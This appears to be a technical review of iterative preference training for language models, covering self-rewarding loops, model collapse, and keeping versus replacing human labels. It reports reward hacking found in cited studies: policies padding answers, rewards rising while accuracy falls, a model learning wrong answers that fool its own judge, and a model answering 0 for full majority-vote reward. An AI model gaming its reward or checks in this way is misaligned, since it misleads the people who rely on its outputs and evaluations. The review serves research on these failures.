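# Adding fresh human labels to each round of iterative preference training

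## What happens when no human labels arrive after the first round

Iterative preference training improves a language model in rounds. In each round, the current model writes answers to a set of prompts, a labeler picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the next model trains on these choices. The labeler can be a person or another model. When it is a model that learned from earlier model labels, its errors can carry over into the next round and grow. Developers can try to limit this by keeping earlier human labels in the training data and by collecting new ones each round.

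The cheapest way to use human labels is to collect some once and have the model produce all later labels. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built the design that most later work copies or criticizes. They used one network, Llama 2 70B, as both the policy that writes answers and the AI labeler that scores them.

Human labels entered the training only at the start. The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. It consisted of 3,200 examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The grading examples were only partly human, because a fine-tuned model wrote the justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

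After that, the loop ran by itself. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. The next model then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model (a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score). The second model trained on 3,964 pairs and the third on 6,942. Neither round trained on the human examples again, so the new pairs replaced them. A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, and it was shown a few prompts and answers from the seed data each time. But the human examples of grading affected later rounds only through the weights each round started from.

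The results were good for their time. Against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44%. The labeler also seemed to improve without new human labels, as its agreement with held-out human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% to 81.7%. This is the paper's best evidence for its approach, but the held-out rankings covered answers that people had written for Open Assistant, not the policy's own latest answers, which the labeler has to judge correctly in the next round.

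Other warning signs were that average answer length grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over the three models and that performance in mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved. Yuan and colleagues wrote that the effect "likely saturates" in realistic settings, and they ran only three rounds in one setting.

### Answers get longer

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one of the successors, gave the same model a third job, judging its own judgments, to train the labeler as well. Without a rule that held length down, the models became excessively verbose. The labeler also developed systematic errors within two rounds of training. After one round, the model nearly always preferred whichever judgment gave the higher score. After two rounds of judge training, it favored scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers.

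If long answers win slightly too often, the policy learns to write longer ones, and the next batch of pairs is built from those longer answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the policy's own probabilities to label pairs and found that winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

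Answers can grow longer even without self-labeling. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated pairs from the current policy and ranked them with PairRM, a fixed outside reward model. In a one-round comparison on Mistral 7B, replacing other models' answers with the policy's own raised the win rate from 16.4% to 25.2% and the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The length-corrected win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.7%, about a third as much. Further rounds raised scores and made the length problem worse.

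So freezing the labeler does not stop length exploitation, but it may still be better than letting the model rank its own answers. Shen and colleagues' model scored 14.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, when it ranked its own answers and 18.8% when PairRM ranked them.

Shen and colleagues start their explanation with the similarity between the two answers in a pair. Two answers from the same policy scored 0.86 on a similarity scale, while answers from different outside models scored 0.64. A labeler has little basis for choosing between such similar answers, and Shen and colleagues suspect that forcing the policy to separate them produces updates that are too large. They change the DPO loss to give a pair more weight when the reference model, the fixed copy against which DPO measures the policy's changes, already favors the answer the labeler chose.

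### The learning signal fades

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the same similarity between chosen and rejected answers but reached the opposite conclusion, that the updates shrink to zero. The DPO update for one pair is a weight between 0 and 1 times the difference between two directions, the one that makes the chosen answer more likely minus the one that makes the rejected answer more likely. Wang and colleagues proved that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The update therefore vanishes if the representations converge and the constant stays bounded.

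They then measured the convergence. In plain self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B, representations of chosen and rejected answers became more and more similar, and the quality gap between them, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. Wang and colleagues call the outcome collapse, but they mean that learning stops. Model collapse in the sense of error that keeps growing as models train on the output of earlier models is another matter, and their own results show nothing of the kind:

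| Self-rewarding rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed model) | 5.96% | 8.73% | 6.3 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 10.99% | 13.29% | 6.7 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 15.71% | 17.00% | 7.7 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 17.08% | 17.54% | 9.4 | 5.74 |
| 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 | 5.66 |

Improvement slows in the last round, with two benchmarks dipping and the other two still rising. This fits the theory, because a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, including any remaining errors.

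The proposed fix takes rejected answers from the seed model when those score lower than the current model's, and chosen answers from a briefly trained "future" model when those score higher. Two rounds of this reached a 29.44% win rate. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, which gave 29.06% when used alone for four rounds. Both methods also improved when a 13-billion-parameter outside judge replaced the model's own scores, but a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference.

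### The proof that self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that these loops improve steadily, when one might expect them to collapse, because repeated rounds make up for a weak initial model. A seed model that spreads its probability thinly over many answers gives itself a poor training signal, and they prove that a single round can then fail whatever the algorithm. Over several rounds, the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, the signal improves, and the effect of the weak start fades exponentially. This would explain why these loops usually make quick early gains and then plateau.

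Everything turns on what the reward is. In the theorem no judge reads the answer and grades it, as in Yuan and colleagues' design. The self-reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to its own answer. Write p for the probability that the model after T rounds gives to its own likeliest answer. With n sampled pairs per round, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem states that with high probability

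Pr[p ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ 1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the probability of the model's top answer is not yet close to 1. On the right, κ₀ measures how diffuse the seed model is, as the average of one divided by the probability of its top answer. The constant c is the lowest probability of any top answer over all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest lead (in log-probability) of a top answer over the runner-up. Both c and γ must be above zero. The proof also assumes realizability, meaning that the class of models being trained contains the exact optimum of each round's objective.

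The promise about weak starts is more limited than it appears, because going from one round to infinitely many can at best halve the bound. Since c is a minimum over all rounds, including round zero, the seed's top answers all have probability at least c, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first.

Human preference appears nowhere in the theorem. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the seed model gives 60% probability to the one people dislike. If the penalty for leaving the previous model has weight one, each ideal round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The disliked answer goes to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, which is success by the theorem's measure. The result therefore protects against only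 one flaw, lack of confidence, and not against a wrong preference held with confidence, although Fu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

If a seed model's most probable answers are mostly the ones people would pick, it still improves by giving them more often. Fu and colleagues cite reasoning experiments in which raw log-probability outperformed trained reward models. The gain depends mainly on how often the seed model's confident answers are also good ones.

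*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had proved much the same convergence for a reward based on majority vote among the model's own answers, but drew the more pessimistic conclusion that if the most likely answer is wrong, training makes the model converge on it.

### Runs longer than four rounds

Researchers have pushed label-free training furthest in mathematics, where the results can be checked against correct answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards based on its own confidence or the majority vote among its answers. Each step draws new answers and computes new rewards, so a long run amounts to many very small rounds.

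At first the majority vote did as well as true labels. Later the reward kept climbing while accuracy fell, which is overoptimization. The researchers tuned four settings across five kinds of reward, and even the most stable combination broke down at around 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding an answer's total probability produced shorter and shorter answers, since each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, which is closely related to the reward in Fu and colleagues' theorem, produced repetition.

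*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained with majority-vote rewards that, by step 846, answered 0 to both a question about a sucrose solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct results, but it received full reward for answering 0 because all its answers agreed.

He and colleagues also trained on 25 single problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Yet training on problems where the favored answer was mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two unseen problems, so bad labels do not always do harm where one would expect. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) showed that a small labeled set can also identify when to stop training before performance falls. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still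 described the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

These are tasks with one right answer, and He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding out of their scope. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) comes closer. It uses DPO on grade-school math problems, with pairs that the model judged itself without seeing the reference solution. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. With the original judge held fixed, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one. When exact correctness replaced the judge and nothing else changed, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not inflate.

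The run went to five rounds, and most of the harm came in the first. After that, the judge's pass rate held near 90% and accuracy stayed flat, so the gap between them remained very large but stopped growing.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether traits grow over many rounds. The researchers planted a trait in a model, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, trained successive models on their predecessors' output, and scored the trait from 1 to 100. When they used plain imitation and restarted from the original model each time, traits mostly held steady or decayed, in some runs over 20 cycles.

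The results differed with DPO, where each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights and used the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting every cycle from the original model removed nearly all of the growth.

Yuan and colleagues' design also carries its weights forward, so it faces the same risk. Wang and colleagues' fix for stalling may be riskier still, because it also pairs new answers with those of the seed model. The gap between the two keeps the gradient from vanishing, but it could also push the model steadily in the direction of the labeler's bias. Wang and colleagues ran their method for at most four rounds and measured benchmark scores, which would not show such a drift.

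Still, Roe and colleagues had no AI labeler in the loop. They used a rule that the newest answer always wins to represent users who prefer the latest model, so the labels were biased in the same direction every cycle. Their result shows what a constant, systematic labeling error can do, but not whether a labeler that learns from its own earlier labels would develop such an error, or whether the error would then grow. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that it could, because each round's reference model passes its bias to the next objective, but the paper proposes this mechanism without measuring it.

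Stalling is very common, and a lack of new human labels is not its only cause. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another model's internal states in words. Gains were large in the early rounds and small later, while repetition increased. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), a speech-synthesis experiment, people labeled 200 new pairs every round, but listener preference still peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

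Runaway preference error is much harder to confirm or rule out, because few experiments have looked for it over many rounds. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) attributes the neglect of drift to the structure of the loop, since detecting drift requires criteria from outside it. For preferences, that means asking people to judge each round's new answers, an expense these designs are meant to avoid.

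## Why adding to human data bounds error and replacing it does not

When a training loop drops its human labels after the start, as Yuan and colleagues' did, the cheapest remedy is to keep those labels, add each round's model labels to them, and train on everything gathered so far. This requires no new human labeling. Research on model collapse has compared replacing data with accumulating it in some detail, but mostly in models that learn to imitate text or images and seldom with preference labels.

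Much of this research builds on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), who combined a small mathematical model with experiments on three kinds of neural network.

### Random error in a regression model

The mathematical model, which they took over from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, is a linear regression in which each model labels data for its successor. That makes it a closer match to an AI labeler than most of the collapse literature, where models generate whole texts or images. An input is a list of d numbers, which one can picture as features of an answer, such as its length or its number of factual claims. The true label is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise with variance σ². The loop runs as follows:

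1. People label T inputs, and least squares finds the weights that fit these labels best.
2. The fitted model labels the same T inputs again. Each new label is the model's prediction plus fresh noise, also with variance σ².
3. The next model trains either on the new labels alone (replace) or on the new labels and all earlier ones (accumulate).
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. By round n, the accumulated data contain one batch of human labels and n − 1 batches of model labels.

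The test error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction for a new input and the true weighted sum. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance one, the error after n rounds is

Replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

Accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Whether new data replaces the human data or is added to it, the resulting error is a multiple of the error of a model trained on the human labels alone. The multiplier is the number of rounds under replacement, but under accumulation it is a sum that never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, however many rounds are run.

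To see why, take a single step. Under replacement, the new labels scatter around the latest model's predictions, so the next fit equals the latest model plus the full error from one batch of noise. The next labeler inherits that error, and the following batch adds another of the same size. Under accumulation, round n trains on n equal batches. The best fit to the n − 1 old batches is the latest model itself, because that is how the loop produced it, and the new batch scatters around the same model. Averaging all n batches therefore leaves the fit where it was, except for the newest noise, which counts for one part in n. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' Theorem 1 puts this as

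ŵₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

The true weights are w*, the fitted weights are ŵₙ, and eᵢ is the shift that round i's noise would cause on its own. Noise is independent across rounds and the test error is squared, so round i contributes 1/i².

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the shared factor is 10/100 = 0.1, and the errors develop like this:

| Round | Replace | Growing, purely synthetic data | Accumulate |
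|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

The middle column controls for the amount of data, since by round ten a model that accumulates data trains on ten times as many labels. In this control, the latest model generates all the labels for the next round, as many as the accumulated data would contain. Averaging over i batches cuts round i's contribution to the error to 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, roughly like log n. At round ten, most of the gap between 1.000 and 0.155 comes from the larger number of labels. Over many rounds, though, extra labels only slow the error's growth, whereas keeping the old data bounds the error.

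Even so, accumulation is never more accurate than using the human labels alone. Their noise, e₁, keeps its full weight in every round, and each later batch adds a little more noise because the model's labels contain no information about people that the first batch lacked. In this regression, it would be best to stop after round one. Preference training has a reason to continue because the policy keeps writing new answers that nobody has labeled. The regression leaves that out, since its inputs are the same in every round.

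The bound extends beyond linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved it for a large family of standard statistical models in the limit of large batches. The family includes logistic regression, which is usually used to train reward models on preference pairs. The proof assumes that inputs come from the same distribution in every round and that estimates have no systematic error. An AI labeler judging a changing policy may well violate both assumptions.

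Turgeman and Tirer (2026) showed in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that when a normal distribution is fitted repeatedly and no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its first value.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a similar bound for maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Their bound holds at finite batch sizes, which need to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

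Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases where accumulation fails, so keeping the real data does not by itself prevent collapse, even when the error is purely random. In one case, the first model is almost perfect, but the second, trained on the real data plus an equal amount of the first model's output, is badly wrong with a fixed probability. The first model assigns a tiny probability to values that never occur in the real data. A batch of its samples has a fair chance of including one such value, and the model family is so sensitive that this one value makes the next model concentrate in a narrow spike around it. Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and doubt that such collapse can happen in smooth models, where a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the output.

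### What happened in neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran their language experiments on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a kindergarten reading level, so "real" data here means only the first round's data. They trained a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 model and Llama 2 models of 12, 42 and about 125 million parameters. For each round, they sampled a new dataset as large as the original from the latest model, then trained a fresh model either on it alone or on all the datasets so far.

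Loss on held-out stories rose under replacement and fell slightly under accumulation, for every model:

| Model and sampling temperature | First round | Round 4, replace | Round 4, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

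Under replacement, the small GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91 by round ten. When the dataset grew each round but was purely synthetic, the model's loss at round four was 2.18, much closer to its loss under replacement than under accumulation. Data volume therefore explains only about a third of the difference between replacement and accumulation at that round, less than expected from the regression, and the old data account for the rest.

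The regression also does not predict that loss falls below its starting point when data accumulates. A likely reason is that later models train on larger datasets and so take more gradient steps. These small models may not have finished learning from a single pass over the original stories.

In a second experiment, GeoDiff, a diffusion model for three-dimensional molecular shapes, was trained for eight rounds, starting from 40,000 examples. Its loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Even under replacement, the loss did not grow steadily as in the formula, but jumped in the first synthetic round and then barely moved.

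The image experiment is the least favorable to accumulation. It used variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and generate new ones from the compressed form, trained on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially one face. Under accumulation, error still rose, though much more slowly, and generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. The models could still represent rare features such as glasses and hats, and reproduced them when given a photograph that contained them, but mostly stopped generating them on their own.

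All of these models started from new weights in each round, and restarting alone had nearly stopped the drift in Roe and colleagues' preference-training runs. The comparison between replacing and accumulating data is fair because both sets of runs restarted, but it does not show how well accumulation would protect against drift when each round continues from the previous round's weights.

### Errors that lean the same way every time

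Random noise is easier to handle because independent errors partly cancel. But many of the errors in self-rewarding loops, such as a bias toward longer answers, are systematic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not analyze systematic errors, but their Theorem 1 applies to them after one substitution. The figures in the next five paragraphs are calculated from that theorem and are not results from the paper.

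Suppose every round of model labeling shifts the fit by the same amount b on top of whatever the labeler inherited, for example by adding a little to the weight on length. Each e from round 2 onward is then equal to b. The shifts add up to (n − 1)b under replacement and to b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) under accumulation.

| Rounds | Replace | Accumulate | Accumulate, with a frozen labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
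| 4 | 3b | 1.08b | 0.75b |
| 10 | 9b | 1.93b | 0.90b |
| 100 | 99b | 4.19b | 0.99b |
| 1,000 | 999b | 6.49b | 0.999b |

So accumulation does not bound this kind of error. The random errors stayed bounded because only their squares added up, but shifts in the same direction add up before they are squared. The total shift still grows very slowly. Each tenfold increase in rounds adds about 2.3b, and accumulation would need some 12,400 rounds to reach the 9b that replacement reaches in ten. In the earlier example, a shift of length 0.1 per round would add only 0.037 to the squared error after ten rounds. After 100 rounds it would add 0.175, more than all the random noise combined. Generating more labels per round would not help, since a shared bias does not average out.

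The last column describes a labeler that never retrains and always has the same bias b relative to people, so its error does not compound. Under replacement, the fit's error reaches b in the second round and stays there, while under accumulation it approaches b from below as human labels make up less and less of the data. This is one reason to expect a fixed outside labeler to be safer than one that learns from its own earlier labels, even if both start with the same bias.

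The logarithm also comes from the original human labels' shrinking share of the weight. If they kept half the weight in every round, the compounding shifts would never exceed b in total, because each round would remove half of the accumulated shift. An error in the human labels themselves enters through e₁ and keeps its full weight under both schemes, so accumulating data does not remove it.

The calculation assumes that b is constant. A labeler whose bias grows as the policy learns to exploit it would do worse, and one that errs only on some kinds of answer might do better.

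The GPT-2 rows in the TinyStories results, which differ only in sampling temperature, fit the calculation. At a temperature of 0.3, a model picks its most probable words more often than its own probabilities imply, and this systematic distortion repeats every round. Under replacement, the loss rose by 4.0 over the first rounds at 0.3, compared with 0.58 at the neutral temperature of 1.0. Under accumulation, the temperature made almost no difference. This is encouraging, but accumulation ran for only four rounds, so any growth had little time to appear.

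Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an older example by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, in which a regression with a penalty on large weights was repeatedly retrained on its own noise-free predictions. Each fit shrank the weights a little, until they reached zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows more generally that biased estimation speeds up collapse in recursive training.

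### Whether a little synthetic data is already too much

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. According to its abstract, training can lead to collapse when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic, and mixing in real data does not fix it.

Their setting is also a regression, but with a single round of training. Some of the labels follow the true weights, and a share p₂ follows synthetic weights that differ from the true ones by a random gap with covariance Δ. The model trains on the mixture. In addition to the usual errors from bias and variance, Dohmatob and colleagues found a third term. When data are plentiful relative to the number of features, it is approximately

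p₂² × tr(Δ)

where tr(Δ) is the expected squared length of the gap. The intuition is that the mixture pulls the fit a fraction p₂ of the way from the true weights to the synthetic ones. More data do not shrink this term as long as the synthetic share stays the same. Reweighting the two sources does not remove it either, unless the weight on synthetic data goes to zero.

"Collapse" here means that error stops falling as the dataset grows. The floor where it stops may be very low. At a synthetic share of 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of the squared gap. In the earlier example of ten features and noise of variance one, if the squared gap is also one, ordinary sampling error is about 10 divided by the number of labels, so it would fall to the level of the floor only at around 100,000 labels. At a share of one half, the floor is a quarter of the squared gap, and sampling error reaches it at 40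 labels. A 1% share of synthetic labels would hardly be noticeable in a preference dataset of a few thousand pairs, though it may matter in a web-scale training run.

The theorem is consistent with the one about accumulation because the two treat the gap differently. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' loop, the synthetic labels come from a model that learned from T human labels, and its error shrinks as T grows. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setting, the gap stays fixed however much data arrive, as it does for a systematically biased labeler. Their formula also reproduces the frozen-labeler column above. After n rounds of accumulation, the synthetic share is (n − 1)/n, and the pull toward the labeler's bias is that fraction of b. As Barzilai and Shamir point out, though, this setting is not iterative, so it cannot show whether error compounds from one labeler to the next.

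The same work found that larger models are generally harmed more by poor synthetic data, at least until the model has about as many parameters as there are training examples. Beyond that point, larger models may become more robust, though not immune. The theory covers a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained, and GPT-2 experiments on a collection of short stories agreed with it.

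Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute much of the disagreement to differing definitions of model collapse. They found eight in the 28 papers they read. Some authors use the term for any increase in error over training on real data alone, and others only for an increase without limit. Still others use it for a loss of variety or of rare cases, or for error that stops falling as the amount of data grows.

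Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from one figure, which plots the error of a face-generating network trained on accumulating data. The error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who made the figure took the rise as evidence of collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the leveling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

If collapse means error that keeps growing, then adding to the human data prevents it when the noise is random and the model is well-behaved, and *Strong Model Collapse* does not describe collapse. But error that stops growing may still be too high. A labeler that settles at a constant preference for padded answers has not collapsed in this sense, but users would still get padded answers.

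Schaeffer and colleagues go further and argue that the threat of model collapse is overstated, partly because the worst results come from replacing data, whereas existing web data remains available after a model is trained. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are assessing a dispute they took part in. Their argument is reasonable for pretraining on web data, but it does not carry over to iterative preference training, where discarding the previous round's pairs is an ordinary design choice.

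### Accumulating on a fixed training budget

The formulas don't account for the extra training that accumulation requires. If every round adds one batch, the tenth model trains on ten batches, and the ten models together process 55 batches, compared with ten under replacement. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a compromise in which all data stay in a pool but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. By round ten, only about a tenth of that sample comes from the original data.

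They compared the three schemes in five settings, including fine-tuning language models and pretraining on TinyStories. Sampling from the pool always gave higher error than full accumulation and lower error than replacement. With sampling, the error leveled off in most cases, whereas under replacement it kept climbing. This is plausibly because the pool still dilutes each round's mistakes, while the smaller sample adds some noise every time.

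Full accumulation also worked in their fine-tuning experiment, which is closer to preference training than the TinyStories runs. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters trained for ten rounds on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of instructions and answers, with about 12,500 examples per round. Loss on real answers rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. However, the models learned to imitate answers rather than judge them.

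Accumulating data preserves most of the variety in a one-dimensional normal distribution. Kazdan and colleagues derived the limit of the variance for this case. With 100 samples per round, their formula gives a permanent loss of about 1.6% of the variance under accumulation, whereas the variance goes to zero if each round's data replaces the last.

They also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model once on each of many mixtures to test whether the number of real examples or their share matters more. Both mattered, but the number explained more of the variation in loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples than that, synthetic data almost always raised it, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture that contained ten times as much real data. Once there is enough human data, leaving out model-made data may therefore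 do more good than collecting more human data to offset it.

### Guarantees when real data keep arriving

None of these schemes reduces error below the limit set by the first human labels, unless the synthetic data happen to smooth over gaps in a very small sample. Driving error toward zero requires new information. Theorems from 2026 cover loops that receive new information in every round, even when the learner cannot tell real data from synthetic.

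In each round, the new real data makes up some fraction of the accumulated pool. Turgeman and Tirer found that, for the normal distribution, the fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if these fractions sum to infinity over all rounds. A constant real share in each new batch, however small, meets this condition. In their experiments with an image diffusion model, quality improved in the first round whenever the new batch included some real data, but when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

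Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, dropped the assumption of a normal distribution. They assume only that the learner would converge at some rate p on clean data and that the distance measure between distributions behaves well under mixing. If a share α of each new batch is real data, the distance to the true distribution after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), up to a logarithmic factor. These assumptions exclude likelihood-based training objectives, including the standard ones for language models.

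They nevertheless fine-tuned a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, its output lost nearly all variety and its predictions of held-out text got steadily worse. With 10% new real text per round, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving. Each round started from the previous round's weights and used only its own data, so this experiment shows the value of adding new real data more than the value of keeping old data.

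*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that improvement is possible without full convergence. In simulations where the share of real data fell quickly but batch size grew with the cube of the round number, the error settled below its starting level but above zero.

All of these guarantees concern convergence to whatever distribution the real data come from. Wang, Niu and Li state as a corollary that if the new real data have a fixed bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution at the same speed. If the bias fades over time, the loop can still reach the true distribution, but no faster than the bias disappears. For preference labels, this means that people who consistently favor longer answers would teach the model that preference, and new labels from the same people would not correct it.

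## Keeping earlier preference labels in the training set

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to preference pairs and then train a policy to score highly on it. The reward model must therefore rank answers from a policy that is learning to raise its score, whereas the models in most collapse research imitate their training data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether old labels help reward models too.

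In their simulation, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled every preference pair, and its score also served as the measure of true quality. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy, a model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
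3. A small reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, trained on some combination of the labels gathered so far. It started from the same checkpoint every round.
4. The policy trained for 6,000 steps to raise the small model's score, with a light penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one that used only the newest labels, which had four.

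### Newest labels, a sample, or everything

Three datasets were compared for training the reward model: the newest 1,000 labels, 1,000 labels sampled from all rounds, and all labels collected so far (4,000 by the fourth round). In all three cases, the policy restarted each round from its supervised checkpoint, the version trained only to imitate example answers.

The researchers tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from that checkpoint. They measured the distance by KL divergence, which expresses how much two models' probabilities for the same answers differ. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the divergence passed about 200, which is clear overoptimization. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with all three datasets. Using all the labels gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead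 in the second round. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone, but the difference means little because the latter had only four seeds.

Using all the labels both keeps the old ones and gives the reward model up to four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of data, and the result from the fixed-size sample supports them, since including old labels without increasing the total made hardly any difference. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 labels that all concern the newest policy's answers, so it does not show how much an old label is worth compared with a new one. But someone deciding whether to discard old labels has already paid for them, so it is enough to know that adding them helped.

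Keeping the old reward models instead of the old labels worked less well. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all reward models so far was not significantly better than using only the latest one. At 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close, by the fourth round, to the result of training on all labels.

Most methods gained little after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues found part of the problem only when they compared the full distributions of scores from the small and gold models, rather than the averages. In every round, the mismatch between the two distributions grew again at high divergence.

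### Restarting the policy

The policy's starting point mattered at least as much as the choice of labels. When the reward model trained on the fixed-size sample and the policy restarted from its supervised checkpoint, results improved every round. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, because by then the policy's answers varied too little for further training to improve them.

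Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its trained policy. Average performance improved from round to round, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover. The compromise did much better with the larger reward model, and they suspect that with more rounds it could match or outperform a full restart.

Restarting also helped in Roe and colleagues' runs. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policy that carried its weights forward failed even though it received 1,000 new, correct labels every round, so good labels do not necessarily repair a policy that has already gone wrong. Restarting avoids this problem but discards the policy's earlier gains, so the policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows.

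### All the labels were correct

The gold model defined true quality, so its labels were correct in every round. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested the effect of keeping earlier labels, not recovery from an AI labeler's errors. The human share of labels in their simulation stayed at 100%. In a self-rewarding loop, only the first batch comes from people, and accumulation preserves the AI labeler's old mistakes along with the human labels. The regression in the previous section suggests that keeping random mistakes is safe but keeping systematic ones is not. A direct test would collect gold labels once, let the small reward model label all later rounds, and compare replacing old labels with accumulating them.

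### Replaying old pairs in a self-labeling loop

DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, comes closer to that situation because the policy does label its own answers. It starts from a model that has already been through one round of DPO. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and scores each one as

β × log(probability under the current policy / probability under the previous policy) − α × length

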